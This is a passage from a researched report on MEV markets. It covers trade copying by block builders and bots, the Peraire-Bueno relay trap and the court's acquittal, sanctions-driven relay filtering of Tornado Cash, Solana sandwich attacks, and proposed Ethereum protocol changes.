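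Adadurov and colleagues applied the model to 2.2 million MEV transactions from September 2024 to August 2025. In their data, a backrun is an arbitrage placed immediately after the trade that created the opportunity.

| Type of trade | Average share of value bid | Total paid to builders | Extra a builder could have taken by copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiches | 95% | $57.8m | $7.3m |
| Backruns | 76% | $18.3m | $5.5m |
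| Other atomic arbitrage | 67% | $18.3m | $24.3m |
| Liquidations | 68% | $7.0m | $12.4m |

Builders could gain $49.4 million, nearly half of what searchers actually paid. They could take much more from liquidations and less contested arbitrage than from sandwiches, where competition has already pushed bids close to the full value of the trade.

These figures estimate builders' incentive to copy trades, but Adadurov and colleagues did not observe any builder copying one. Among valuable trades, the share that searchers bid tends to level off, and the estimates depend on interpreting that level as the amount needed to deter copying. Ordinary competition could produce the same pattern. Arbitrageurs in the table bid 67% of the value on the average trade but only 35% of the total value, so they must have bid much smaller shares on the largest trades, where a searcher afraid of copying should have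 bid the most. Either the searchers trusted the builders, or the builders couldn't have copied as much as Adadurov and colleagues assume. The researchers work at nuConstruct, which sells an alternative way of building blocks.

The model also leaves out a builder's future business. A searcher can see on the chain that someone else made its trade, and can stop sending bundles to the builder responsible. Beaverbuild's experience shows how much a builder can lose when its customers go elsewhere. The threat is weaker against Titan because a searcher that avoids Titan gives up access to half of the blocks.

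*No Place to Hide* (2026) offers some indirect evidence on whether builders abuse what they see. Private trades still suffer sandwich attacks, and builders are obvious suspects because they can read those trades. The paper compared each large builder's share of these attacks with its share of blocks between November 2025 and April 2026. Titan's blocks contained 13–24% more attacks than its share of blocks would predict, while some of the other large builders had more than predicted and some had fewer. No large builder stood out enough to suggest that it was the source. The test would miss a leak that affected all builders equally, and it covers users' trades, so it can't show whether builders copy searchers' bundles.

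A builder that works with its own searcher has a stronger motive to look at the trades other searchers send it. Rosenmayr and Samadi suspect that the team behind the builder bobTheBuilder also runs the second-largest sandwich bot, which appears to pass all its profits to that builder. Its main rival, Jaredfromsubway, sends bundles to the larger builders but not to bobTheBuilder. Jaredfromsubway's operator may want to hide its trades from a competitor. But the bot also avoids Eureka, another small builder, so the operator may just be skipping builders that rarely win.

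## What happens when bots attack other bots, and can a court step in?

Builders can copy a searcher's trade, and so can other bots, some of which copy any profitable transaction they can read. Some people set traps for bots by offering them trades that only look profitable. US prosecutors brought their first criminal case over such a trap in 2024, and a judge acquitted both defendants in November 2026.

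### Bots that copy whatever pays

Most searchers look for one kind of trade, such as a price gap between two pools, but a generalized frontrunner looks for any pending transaction it can profit from copying. It simulates each one with the sender's address replaced by its owner's. If the altered version would make money, the bot sends it with a higher fee, and the owner doesn't need to know why the transaction is profitable.

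The first well-known account of these bots is Paradigm's *Ethereum is a Dark Forest*, an essay from August 2020. Someone had accidentally sent tokens worth about $12,000 to a Uniswap contract, and anyone who called the right function could withdraw them. A Paradigm researcher wanted to rescue the tokens for their owner, but expected a bot to copy any plain withdrawal. The researcher and several engineers hid the withdrawal inside a new contract that would do nothing until a separate transaction switched it on. Both transactions had to go into the same block, so that no bot would have time to work out what they did together.

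The plan failed because the service that the team used to reach the network kept rejecting the second transaction, and it slipped into a later block. Someone else took the money within seconds of that transaction reaching the mempool.

The failed rescue shows that a pending transaction was much riskier than a flaw nobody had pointed out, though one case can't show how common these bots were. The tokens had sat untouched on a public chain for about eight hours. The essay advised anyone in the same position to send the transaction directly to a miner, which private bundles later made routine. It also predicted that miners would start copying trades themselves, and searchers now worry that builders will do the same.

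### Copying a theft

A private route hides a transaction only until it is in a block. After that, bots can copy the trick from the chain if it works more than once.

This may be how bots joined the attack on sBOLD on November 18, 2026. The asset manager K3 Capital runs sBOLD, which is a vault, a contract that pools deposits and invests them. Depositors put in a dollar token called BOLD and receive shares. CoinLab's *K3 Capital pauses sBOLD after exploit drains about $3.42M* (2026) summarises an on-chain investigation by the data firm Bitquery, which traced the loss to how the vault valued its shares. The formula left out ETH collateral below a set amount. Attackers bought shares while this collateral didn't count, converted it into BOLD, which did count, and redeemed the shares at the higher value. K3 Capital blamed a failure in the permissions for converting tokens, which may be another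 part of the same flaw.

About $3.42 million left the vault in 8 minutes and 12 seconds, or 41 slots. Bitquery counted 97 transactions, and Radar Digital's *Ethereum* (2026) reports how it divided up the money:

- A single copying bot withdrew $1.91 million, or 56% of the total, but spent much of it on fees.
- The original attacker's wallet and another wallet that it had funded received about $520,000, or 15%.
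- Builders collected about $1.78 million in fees from bots competing for position. In one block the bidding reached 44 ETH, about $77,000 at that day's price.

These amounts overlap, because the bots presumably paid the fees out of what they took. According to K3 Capital, builders passed practically all of the fees on to validators, as they should in a builder auction when several builders receive bids for the same opportunity. If K3 Capital is right, about half of the stolen money went to validators who had not attacked anyone. Radar Digital reports no evidence that the validators or builders took part deliberately.

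Copying reduces the reward for discovering a flaw, so in principle it could discourage attackers. It didn't help sBOLD's depositors, who lost the money whoever took it, and more bots withdrawing at once left less time to respond. The security firm Blockaid published its first alert about 25 minutes after the attack began. White reports in *K3 Capital's yield-bearing sBOLD vault drained in flash loan attack* that K3 Capital paused the vault after 40 minutes, when the money had been gone for half an hour. The company then offered a reward of 15% of anything returned.

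An attack on Makina, another investment project, allowed even less time. The monitoring firm Hypernative detected an attempt one Ethereum block, or about 12 seconds, before the main exploit. Rekt's *Makina* reports that a bot then front-ran the attacker by copying the exploit and executing it first. Makina's security council paused its products but could not reverse the loss, so the victims had to bargain with the bot's owner. An on-chain message to one of the addresses involved in the front-running offered to let the owner keep up to 102.3 ETH for returning 920.7 ETH within 24 hours, and threatened legal action otherwise.

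### Baiting a bot

A bot that copies or sandwiches other people's transactions has to act within seconds on data that strangers supply. Anyone who works out its rules can send a transaction that fits them but will cost the bot money. Bots guard against this by simulating each trade first, so a trap has to make the real trade turn out differently from the simulated one.

Sandwich bots make especially good targets because they need large balances of their own, and a trap can take whatever a bot keeps in its contract. They can't fund a sandwich with a flash loan because the loan must be repaid within one transaction and a sandwich takes several.

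In June 2026 an attacker trapped jaredfromsubway, the bot that had dominated sandwiching for years. *Главный криптопаразит попал в ловушку* ("The main crypto-parasite has fallen into a trap"; Antipov, 2026) puts the loss at $15 million and describes the attacker as unknown. Rosenmayr and Samadi put the loss above $15 million, while other reports put it at $7.5 million. The higher figure has better support, but the reason for the difference is unclear.

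### The trap of April 2023

The Peraire-Bueno case involved a more elaborate trap. Prosecutors said that James and Anton Peraire-Bueno, brothers who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, planned the operation for months. According to the news site ForkLog, they acquired 16 validators, which required deposits of 32 ETH each, or 512 ETH in total. Flashbots dates the incident to April 3, 2023.

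A sandwich bot normally relies on its bundle running as a whole and on the relay hiding the block until the validator commits to it. The brothers got around both protections:

1. They sent eight bait transactions that looked like ordinary orders worth sandwiching.
2. Sandwich bots built bundles around the bait, and the bundles went into a block that one of the brothers' validators was due to propose.
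3. The validator signed a block header in which two important fields were set to zero. The relay, Ultrasound, did not check those fields and released the full block.
4. Now able to read the bots' trades, the brothers replaced some of the block's transactions with their own. The bots' purchases went ahead, but the sales that should have followed could no longer recover the money.

The pricing rule for an automated market maker explains why a bot can lose nearly everything this way. Suppose a pool holds 10,000 USDC and 10,000 units of some obscure token. A bot that spends $1 million in the pool receives about 9,901 tokens and drives the price up enormously. If someone else then sells 10,000 tokens to the pool, they collect almost exactly $1 million, and the bot's tokens would now fetch about $4,900. At the trial, prosecutors gave the example of a bot that had paid $2.3 million in USDC for Shiba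 Inu tokens worth $8.25, as Chowdhary reports in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (2026).

The operation took about $25 million in 12 seconds from bots that had tried to profit at the expense of what looked like an ordinary user.

### A hung jury

In May 2024, prosecutors in Manhattan charged the brothers with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering. Wire fraud, a broad US offence, covers obtaining money or property by deception over electronic communications. ForkLog reported that in closing arguments, a prosecutor conceded that no specific law on blockchain fraud existed, but told the jury that even on Ethereum "you cannot lie and deceive people for personal gain".

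The defence called the operation a legitimate trading strategy. One dispute was over whether running a validator implies a promise to follow the protocol honestly, an idea the government's critics called the "honest validator" theory. The advocacy group Coin Center filed a brief against it. If a court accepted the theory, departing from the expected behaviour of a piece of software could amount to lying to everyone who relied on it.

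Jurors repeatedly asked for definitions of terms such as "unlawful" and "misleading". In a note to the judge, quoted by Blockworks, they wrote: "Some cried. Many have not slept." They deliberated for three days without agreeing, and Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on November 7, 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025).

The defence asked Clarke to acquit the brothers without a second trial. In a supporting brief that December, the DeFi Education Fund (2025), an industry advocacy group, argued that prosecutors were inventing rules for software developers after the fact. It said the government had not identified any existing rule on the limits of developers' criminal liability that the brothers had broken.

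### Why the judge acquitted

Clarke acquitted both brothers of all charges on November 16, 2026. She had to read the trial evidence in the way most favourable to the government, and found that even then it could not support a conviction.

Her decision depended on whether there had been a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that could influence its recipient's decision. The two zeros in the block header were false, but the relay never checked them. As Chowdhary reports, Clarke found that the falsified fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". She also found no misrepresentation in the brothers' transactions, which she said "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. The scheme may have gone against the spirit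 of MEV-Boost, the software that runs the builder auction, but this did not make it fraud. The laundering charge also failed because it required the money to be the proceeds of wire fraud.

Under this reasoning, the relay's failure to check the fields both made the $25 million available and defeated the fraud charge. If the relay had checked them, it would presumably have rejected the header and the trap would have failed. It didn't, so the trap worked without the false fields deceiving anyone.

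One could reasonably object that the signature itself could be the lie, whatever the fields contained, if the brothers never intended to keep to the block. A signed header is supposed to commit a validator to a block, and the relay released the block because it had received one. Coin Center opposed a theory close to this. The theory is also hard to reconcile with Clarke's description of Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use", since it is hard to infer a promise where nobody has agreed to any rules.

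CoinLab's *Judge acquits Peraire-Bueno brothers in $25M Ethereum MEV case* (2026) stresses that the ruling does not make every MEV strategy or software exploit lawful. Clarke said that the question was not whether the conduct was moral or violated laws the government had not charged. A prosecutor in another case could bring charges under a computer-crime law, for example. Other judges do not have to follow a decision by a single trial court, and the owners of the drained bots could still bring civil claims, which require less proof.

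The criminal case against the brothers is over. Clarke told the court's clerk to close it, and there will be no retrial. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Martin Linen Supply* (1977) that prosecutors cannot appeal when a judge acquits defendants after a jury has deadlocked.

### How far other laws reach

Before Clarke, another judge had also found that a platform without rules makes fraud hard to prove. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg used large trades to inflate the price of a token on Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain. He then borrowed about $110 million against his inflated position. A jury convicted him, but Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the verdict in 2025. On the wire fraud charge, he found that prosecutors had not shown a material misrepresentation, because Mango Markets had no rules or instructions about borrowing that could have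 made Eisenberg's conduct an implicit lie.

The two rulings suggest that a searcher would be easier to prosecute for breaking an explicit written promise than for exploiting a gap in the code. Relays and builders, which are mostly run by identifiable organisations, could require validators and searchers to accept written terms before connecting. Those terms would not cover bots that use only the public mempool.

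The judge overturned Eisenberg's convictions for commodities fraud and manipulation on different grounds, finding that the government had tried him in the wrong place. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) explains that Eisenberg was not in New York when he made the trades. The prosecutors' best links to the city, a Mango Markets user who lived there and a technology supplier to one of the trading platforms, were not enough. Prosecutors could face the same difficulty with many searchers, whose trades pass through computers all over the world.

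The legal theory behind the commodities charges therefore survived. Rule 180.1 of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, forbids manipulative schemes as well as false statements. goodcrypto's *MEV law after Avi Eisenberg's (partial) victory* points out that a case under this rule need not involve a lie. The rule is thus a more plausible threat than wire fraud law to sandwiching, which deliberately moves the price against a user. A regulator would still have to persuade a court that buying openly on a public exchange is manipulative when the only victim is the user whose trade executes next.

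Both the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filed civil cases against Eisenberg in January 2023, so US regulators claim power over manipulation on decentralised exchanges. The CFTC can pursue fraud and manipulation in ordinary trading of commodities, which it considers to include ETH, but it does not supervise that trading day to day. The SEC's authority depends on whether a token counts as a security.

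The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), fully in force since December 30, 2024, bans insider dealing and market manipulation in tokens that trade on EU platforms. The ban also covers trades in those tokens made elsewhere, including outside the EU. Manipulation includes trades that give misleading signals or set an artificial price without a legitimate reason, so an authority does not have to prove that the trader lied to anyone. As written, the ban applies to sandwich bots more easily than US wire fraud law does.

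MiCA also requires firms that arrange or execute trades professionally to watch for signs of abuse and report them, including signs in how the blockchain operates. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which drafts the detailed standards for these reports, named MEV as an example when it consulted on them in 2024, and later published a study of MEV's implications for crypto markets. But MEV includes useful arbitrage as well as sandwiching, so a suspicious pattern is only a reason to investigate. National authorities would then have to identify the searcher, and many searchers are known only by an address.

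### Punishing an owner and stopping a bot

A court can imprison or fine a bot's owner, order the owner to stop, or make the owner give back money, but it needs to know who the owner is. Wintermute, a company with offices and staff, has good reason to care about a ruling on sandwiching or manipulation. The owner of an unidentified address has much less to fear, and whoever drained jaredfromsubway may never be taken to court.

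Courts are also too slow to stop these attacks. The Peraire-Buenos' trap took 12 seconds. The indictment came 13 months later and the ruling more than three and a half years later. Even a faster court would not have helped the bots' owners, because no judge can hear a case within one slot. At sBOLD, the theft lasted eight minutes and K3 Capital could already pause its own contracts, but it still paused them too late.

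The threat of punishment can still change what people attempt. Every known firm would have learned from a conviction that exploiting a relay could lead to prison, and the acquittal weakens that warning. A conviction would not have stopped the sandwich bots, whose owners were the victims in the case. In the years after the trap, jaredfromsubway alone paid most of the priority fees in sandwiching.

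Relay operators fixed the flaw with a software patch in April 2023, more than a year before prosecutors charged anyone.

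## What happened when intermediaries tried to shut out some transactions?

Relays and builders can refuse a transaction as well as copy it. After the US sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, relays that handled about half of Ethereum's blocks stopped carrying its transactions. The transactions still reached the chain, but took about 20 seconds longer than others. In March 2024 Jito, the company behind Solana's main MEV system, closed a feed that let bots read pending trades. Sandwich attacks dropped abruptly at first, but bots then carried them out in other ways.

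### Tornado Cash and the relays that filtered it

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that hide where money came from. A user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ETH, into a pool of identical deposits and later withdraws it to a new address. Anyone can see the deposits and withdrawals, but not which deposit a withdrawal belongs to. On August 8, 2022, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US sanctions, blacklisted the contracts, saying that people had laundered more than $7 billion through them. The developers couldn't switch the contracts off because they had given up their power to change them in 2020.

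US sanctions law forbids dealings with anything on the sanctions list, but it was unclear whether putting a stranger's transaction into a block counted as a dealing. Some operators avoided such transactions rather than risk breaking the law. Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues (2023) found in *Blockchain Censorship* that Ethermine, a large mining pool, produced about 203 blocks a day containing Tornado Cash transactions before the sanctions and about 21 afterward. Other large miners' counts fell by 50–65%, partly because fewer people were using Tornado Cash.

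Ethereum replaced its miners with validators five weeks later, and much of the filtering moved to the relays. Flashbots' relay carried 46% of all blocks over the next two months, and none of those blocks contained a Tornado Cash transaction. A validator that took blocks only from this relay also excluded these transactions, even if its owner hadn't thought about it. Blockworks' *Is Ethereum Censorship a Concern Post-Merge?* pointed out that many relay operators were ordinary companies under US jurisdiction.

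The tracking site MEV Watch publishes the share of Ethereum's traffic that passes through filtering relays. Haig reported in *'Sad Milestone in Censorship' Puts Pressure on Flashbots and MEV Players* that the share had passed half by mid-October 2022. It later peaked at 79% and then began to fall, according to Blockworks' *Ethereum Reverses Post-Merge Censorship Trend*.

| Period | Share that passed through filtering operators | Source |
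|---|---|---|
| September 15–November 15, 2022 | at least 46% of blocks | Wahrstätter and colleagues |
| Mid-October 2022 | more than half of blocks | MEV Watch, reported by Haig |
| Peak | 79% of blocks | MEV Watch, reported by Blockworks |
| About a month after the peak | roughly 70% of blocks | MEV Watch, reported by Blockworks |
| Late November 2026 | about 16% of relay deliveries | MEV Watch |

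A block counts towards these figures if its relay had a filtering policy, even if no Tornado Cash transaction was waiting at the time. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that every relay whose operator promised to filter still let some sanctioned transactions through, mostly around the days when OFAC changed its list. For example, OFAC added new addresses on November 8, 2022, but Flashbots didn't update its relay until November 10.

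Wahrstätter and colleagues measured the delay by comparing Tornado Cash transactions with others that paid a similar fee and appeared in the same blocks. In November 2022, the Tornado Cash transactions spent an average of 29.3 seconds in the mempool, compared with 8.7 seconds for the others. In August, the Tornado Cash average was 15.8 seconds.

### Why refusal by half of the blocks adds only seconds

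Suppose that a share c of blocks excludes a transaction, and that whether one block excludes it doesn't depend on what earlier blocks did. Then:

```
chance of still waiting after n blocks = c^n
average wait                           = 1 / (1 − c) slots of 12 seconds
```

| Share of blocks that exclude it | Average wait | Chance of still waiting after 5 blocks (1 minute) | After 25 blocks (5 minutes) |
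|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 seconds | 3% | almost zero |
| 79% | 57 seconds | 31% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 2 minutes | 59% | 7% |
| 99% | 20 minutes | 95% | 78% |

The wait for a refused transaction grows slowly until almost all intermediaries refuse it. Blockworks put the threshold at about 99% and wrote that anything below it left Ethereum "censorship free". That is too generous, since at 99% one refused transaction in five would still be waiting after half an hour.

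The measured delay fits this model reasonably well. Tornado Cash transactions waited 20.6 seconds longer than comparable ones, or about 1.7 slots. In the model, a transaction waits that much longer when about 63% of blocks exclude it. That share is between the two-month average of 46% and the later peak of 79%.

It is fair to assume that the relays' filters affect each block independently, because Ethereum picks each slot's validator at random. That assumption is weaker for builders, because a builder with the best private transactions may win many blocks in a row while prices are moving. A transaction that it refuses can then wait much longer than the average. Operators can also all change their policies at once, for example after a court ruling.

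The formula fails altogether if validators refuse to build on other people's blocks that contain the unwanted transaction. Martin Köppelmann, a co-founder of the blockchain company Gnosis, warned in October 2022 that if the filtering validators did this, they would eventually produce the only accepted chain. Wahrstätter and colleagues prove that no proof-of-stake chain can guarantee inclusion once more than half of its validators censor. But the "more than half" in the news that October was the share of blocks that came from filtering relays, and a validator could take its own blocks from such a relay and still vote for everybody else's. In *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a 2024 staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues saw no effort to reject blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions.

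### Did anything stay out for good?

Transactions with Tornado Cash kept reaching the chain throughout the period Brownworth and colleagues studied, which ended in December 2023. *Censorship Resistance and Compliance Behavior in the Ethereum Consensus Mechanism* also concludes that partial enforcement can't remove sanctioned transactions from the network.

Use of Tornado Cash fell by 90% after the sanctions. Wahrstätter and colleagues counted 16,347 deposits and withdrawals in July 2022 and 1,630 in October. This was probably because the Tornado Cash website went offline, some exchanges blocked transfers involving its addresses, and many users didn't want to use a sanctioned service. A delay of 20 seconds can't explain the fall, because users often wait on purpose between deposit and withdrawal to make the two harder to connect. The amount of money in the pools also fell at first, but in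 every pool except the one for 100 ETH deposits, the average balance after the sanctions was higher than before.

Users with USDC in the Tornado Cash contracts did lose access to it completely when Circle, which issues the token, froze all of it. Circle could do this because the token's contract lets the company block any address. Waiting for a validator willing to include the transaction didn't help, since every validator runs the same token contract, which rejects the transfer.

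Filtering became stricter a year after the sanctions. On August 17, 2023, a US court ruled that OFAC could sanction smart contracts. By the end of the month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped including Tornado Cash transactions. Brownworth and colleagues think the ruling removed doubts about OFAC's authority. The timing supports this explanation, because several large builders stopped including the transactions at about the same time.

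For the rest of that year, Titan built nearly all of the large builders' blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions, though it was then much smaller, with 10.6% of the market. If only 10.6% of blocks accept a transaction, the average wait is just under two minutes. Brownworth and colleagues call this dependence on one company fragile. If Titan had refused the transactions, they would have taken longer, but small builders and validators that assembled their own blocks could still have included them. If only the roughly 7.5% of blocks that Zhang and colleagues found outside the builder auction accepted a transaction, the average wait would be a little over two and a half minutes.

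Blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions earned up to 23% less in priority fees than other blocks, so unusually high fees don't explain why some builders included them. Brownworth and colleagues conclude that these builders acted on principle. Another possible reason is inertia, since block-building software includes any transaction that pays unless someone programs it not to.

The US took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list in March 2025. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) tracked its use on Ethereum and two other chains until that June and found no rebound. Users had only three months to return, but the result is further evidence that relay filters had not kept them away.

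Some relays still filter transactions, because OFAC's list contains other Ethereum addresses. In late November 2026, MEV Watch classified two relays as filtering, Flashbots' relay and bloXroute Regulated. They made 16% of deliveries, but that share is a poor guide to how many blocks would exclude a sanctioned transaction, because several relays often deliver the same block. In the 24 hours that MEV Watch's page covered, relays made 18,288 deliveries of only 6,468 blocks, and bloXroute Regulated alone delivered 2,776 of those blocks, or about 43%. This higher share doesn't measure how often filtering keeps a transaction out, because most blocks contain nothing for the relay to reject, and a builder whose block does can send it through a neutral relay instead. A filtering relay can keep a transaction out only when the validator doesn't use any other relay.

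### What a delay costs a bot

A Tornado Cash withdrawal has no deadline, so its owner can wait. *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026) gives examples of transactions that can't be delayed, such as a bid in an auction that is about to close or an order to sell a token once its price falls to a set level. Arbitrage usually can't be delayed by even one block.

The exclusion formula needs one more term to show the difference. Let s be the chance that a trade still worth making now will still be worth making one block later. The bot gets the trade if the first block accepts it, or if that block refuses, the trade survives and the next block accepts it, and so on:

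```
chance of getting the trade = (1 − c) × [1 + cs + (cs)² + …]
                            = (1 − c) / (1 − cs)
```

| Share of blocks that exclude the bot | Arbitrage that lasts one block (s = 0) | Trade with an even chance of surviving each block (s = 0.5) | Slow trade (s = 0.99) | Payment with no deadline (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 67% | 99% | 100% |
| 90% | 10% | 18% | 92% | 100% |
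| 99% | 1% | 2% | 50% | 100% |

When the builders of 90% of blocks exclude a bot, its owner can still make any payment and can withdraw the bot's money within minutes. But the bot loses 90% of its one-block trades to rivals, while its servers and data cost as much as before. Builders can therefore put a bot out of business even though they can't keep its owner off the chain.

A builder that refuses a bot also loses the bot's bid, so it gains only if it makes more money some other way, such as by running a competing searcher or keeping a larger customer happy. A builder that wins about half of all blocks, as Titan now does, could prevent about half of a bot's one-block trades on its own.

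Commercial exclusion can hurt ordinary users more than bots, even without a blacklist. On BNB Smart Chain, a faster chain associated with the exchange Binance, only approved builders may bid. *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) found that these builders routinely leave out valid transactions that pay low fees or aren't arbitrage when including them would reduce profit. Transactions from outside the builders' private connections also tend to arrive tens of milliseconds later, which is too late to compete for a block.

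### Jito closes its mempool

Solana has never had a public mempool of its own. It sends each transaction directly to the validators due to produce the next few blocks. But validators that used Jito's software held incoming transactions for up to 200 milliseconds and showed them to subscribed searchers, which gave the searchers time to build a sandwich attack.

*No Place to Hide* counts sandwich attacks on Solana from July 2023 to June 2026. They rose above 100,000 a day in early 2024 and peaked at 125,169 just before Jito closed the feed that March, citing "negative externalities impacting users on Solana". Attacks then dropped abruptly but never stopped.

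Three organisations later acted against validators they believed were helping the attackers. Owners of Solana's coin can delegate it to a validator, and a validator with more coins behind it produces more blocks and earns more. The Solana Foundation, which supports the chain's development, removed some validators from its delegation programme in June 2024. Marinade, which delegates coins for many owners, blocked others in February 2025. Jito's own delegation pool took similar action in October 2025. These organisations could take away the coins they had directed to a validator, but they could not expel it from Solana.

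| Period starting with | Attacks per day | Share of attacks within one block | Share in blocks of validators with unusually many attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023: Jito's feed open | 9,000 | 61% | 50% |
| March 2024: feed closed | 28,000 | 88% | 7% |
| June 2024: Solana Foundation acts | 46,000 | 85% | 16% |
| February 2025: Marinade acts | 26,000 | 21% | 9% |
| October 2025: Jito's pool acts | 20,000 | 4% | 2% |

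The average of 9,000 for the first period is misleading because it includes months with hardly any attacks. The 28,000 a day after the closure was a large improvement on the peak. But these are raw counts, so they also vary with the amount of trading on Solana, and there is no similar chain that kept its feed open for comparison.

Some validators may have replaced Jito's feed with private access for selected bots. In the eight months after June 2024, the blocks of 172 validators each contained at least 1.5 times as many attacks as the validator's share of blocks would predict. *No Place to Hide* treats this excess as evidence that particular validators were leaking trades, but it doesn't identify any private feed. Most attacks landed in other validators' blocks, but the 172 could still have leaked some of those trades, because Solana sends a trade to several upcoming validators, and one of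 them could leak it before another includes it.

The measures against validators seem to have changed how bots attacked more than how often. Bots increasingly put their purchase and sale in separate blocks, usually from different validators, and by the last period 96% of attacks worked this way. This is riskier for the bot, since other people's trades can move the price between the two trades. Even so, 8,631 bots made 28 million attacks over the three years and kept about $345 million after fees.

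The apps that victims used are the best remaining clue. Axiom, a trading app, accounted for 41% of victims in the second quarter of 2025 and at least 37% in each later quarter. That was 13 to 21 times its share of trades, though counting only attacks with a single victim roughly halves that ratio. Almost all of the Axiom transactions carried a marker meant to stop Jito's system from placing other transactions ahead of them. But the marker applies only inside a Jito bundle, and most of the attacks showed no sign of using one. Axiom itself may not be leaking anything, because apps like it handle many thinly traded tokens, which are easier to sandwich.

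The later counts are also less certain than the earlier ones. A bot that buys a fast-rising token and sells the same amount a few seconds later looks much like a sandwich bot if someone else happens to buy in between. *No Place to Hide* reduces such mistakes by counting only bots that show this pattern at least 100 times and in at least a quarter of their trades, usually at a profit. Some quick traders could still meet these criteria.

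Hiding pending trades has worked much better on other chains. *No Place to Hide* found no persistent sandwich bots on Arbitrum or on Monad, a newer chain that forwards transactions in much the same way as Solana. On Ethereum, it found 30,607 attacks on privately sent trades in three years, all by seven bots that probably belong to one operator. The bots earned about $255,000 after fees. The paper found far fewer attacks in late 2024 than *Sandwiched and Silent* had reported, partly because gaps in the mempool data had made some public trades look private.

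Even on Ethereum, private trades are often visible to selected searchers. About 63% of the victims' trades appeared in the records of services that show pending trades to searchers and share the resulting arbitrage profits with users. Blink, one of these services, shows approved searchers the whole transaction. Two others, MEV-Share and MEVBlocker, reveal less, but a searcher can combine their feeds. MEV-Share publishes some details of a trade with a scrambled version of its identifier. MEVBlocker publishes unscrambled identifiers but removes sensitive details and mixes in decoys. A searcher can scramble MEVBlocker's identifiers in the same way and look for matches in MEV-Share's feed. A match shows that the trade is real and may supply some of the missing details.

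### Can new rules weaken the gatekeepers?

Ethereum's developers have proposed three changes that would make it harder for relays and builders to control which transactions reach the chain. Each would remove a different part of that control, and none had taken effect by the end of November 2026.

EIP-7732 would write builder separation into Ethereum's protocol, which would take over the relays' job of guaranteeing delivery and payment. Under this change, a builder deposits ETH with the protocol and signs a bid committing it to a particular block. The validator accepts a bid before seeing the transactions, and the builder then publishes them. A group of other validators votes on whether the transactions arrived in time. The builder owes its bid even if it publishes nothing.

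A validator could therefore deal with builders directly, and a relay's filter would matter much less. Builders could still read searchers' bundles and would still choose the transactions, so the change wouldn't have helped Tornado Cash users after August 2023, when the builders themselves were refusing their transactions. It would also let the winning builder pay its bid and leave the block empty if prices move against its trades before it has to publish. That would delay every transaction the block was going to include.

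EIP-7732 is part of the Glamsterdam upgrade, which Chowdhary had expected to reach the Hoodi test network in late October. On November 30, EconoTimes' *Ethereum Sets Dec. 15 Hoodi Test After Glamsterdam Review Finds 200 Issues* (2026) reported that the Hoodi date was now December 15 and gave no date for Ethereum itself. The security firm ChainSecurity had reviewed how the upgrade would affect existing smart contracts. For 24 of its 200 findings, contract owners would have to upgrade or move a contract.

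EIP-7805 proposes inclusion lists to counter builders that refuse transactions. In each slot, 16 randomly chosen validators would each publish a list of transactions they had seen in the mempool. The next block would have to include those transactions unless it was full or they were no longer valid. Other validators would vote against a block that left out a listed transaction for any other reason, so a builder could no longer win with such a block.

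One willing validator out of 16 is enough to list a transaction. If 90% of validators refuse to list it, the chance that all 16 refuse is 0.9^16, or about 19%, and the average wait falls from two minutes to about 15 seconds. If 99% refuse, the average wait falls from 20 minutes to about 80 seconds. These figures hold only if a majority of validators still enforce the lists, including those that wouldn't have listed the transaction themselves.

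Inclusion lists would help payments much more than arbitrage, because they guarantee a transaction a place somewhere in the block but don't stop a builder from putting its own trade first. They also cover only transactions in the public mempool, so they would not protect a searcher that sends private bundles.

With encrypted mempools, users would encrypt their transactions before sending them, and a group of key holders would decrypt them only after the order was final. A builder couldn't read a trade in time to copy or sandwich it, or to tell whether it involved a sanctioned contract. It might still refuse transactions from particular senders, if their addresses stayed visible, or refuse all encrypted transactions, though inclusion lists could make a blanket refusal harder.

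Encryption would hinder useful trades too. *No Place to Hide* points out that arbitrageurs would learn of a trade later, so prices would take longer to correct and users might receive smaller rebates. Encryption also can't protect a trade that a wallet or app leaks before encrypting it.

Bots can get ahead of some trades without seeing them first. On Base, where the sequencer keeps pending transactions private, three wallets bought a different token with a similar amount of ETH about every two minutes, more than 230 times. A bot predicted the purchases from this pattern and bought each token a block or two earlier.

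## Could anyone pause the whole market?

Nobody can stop every bot on every chain with one decision, but many people can stop part of the market. Token issuers can freeze balances, managers can often close a lending protocol, and a small group of companies can halt some blockchains, though not Ethereum. Most of these controls are far too slow to block a bot's trade, and are used mainly to stop thieves from moving stolen money out of reach.

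### Who holds a switch at each layer

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) classifies emergency powers by how much they stop and who may use them. A power can cover a whole chain, one token, one protocol, one feature of a protocol or one account. It may be held by a few people with keys, an appointed council or everyone entitled to vote. The table gives a documented use at each layer of this market.

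| Layer | Who decides | Documented use | How long it took | What kept running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bot | Its owner | SCP's retreat from arbitrage, from December 2025 | An owner can stop a bot at once; SCP's share shrank over months | Every other bot, including rivals that took over SCP's trades |
| One token | Its issuer | Tether and Circle froze about $1.8 billion after the Binance theft, October 2026 | 37 and 40 minutes after the main theft | Other tokens, and the same tokens in other wallets |
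| One protocol | Its managers or a council | Radiant Capital paused its lending markets, October 2024 | Just under 2 hours | Other protocols on the same chains |
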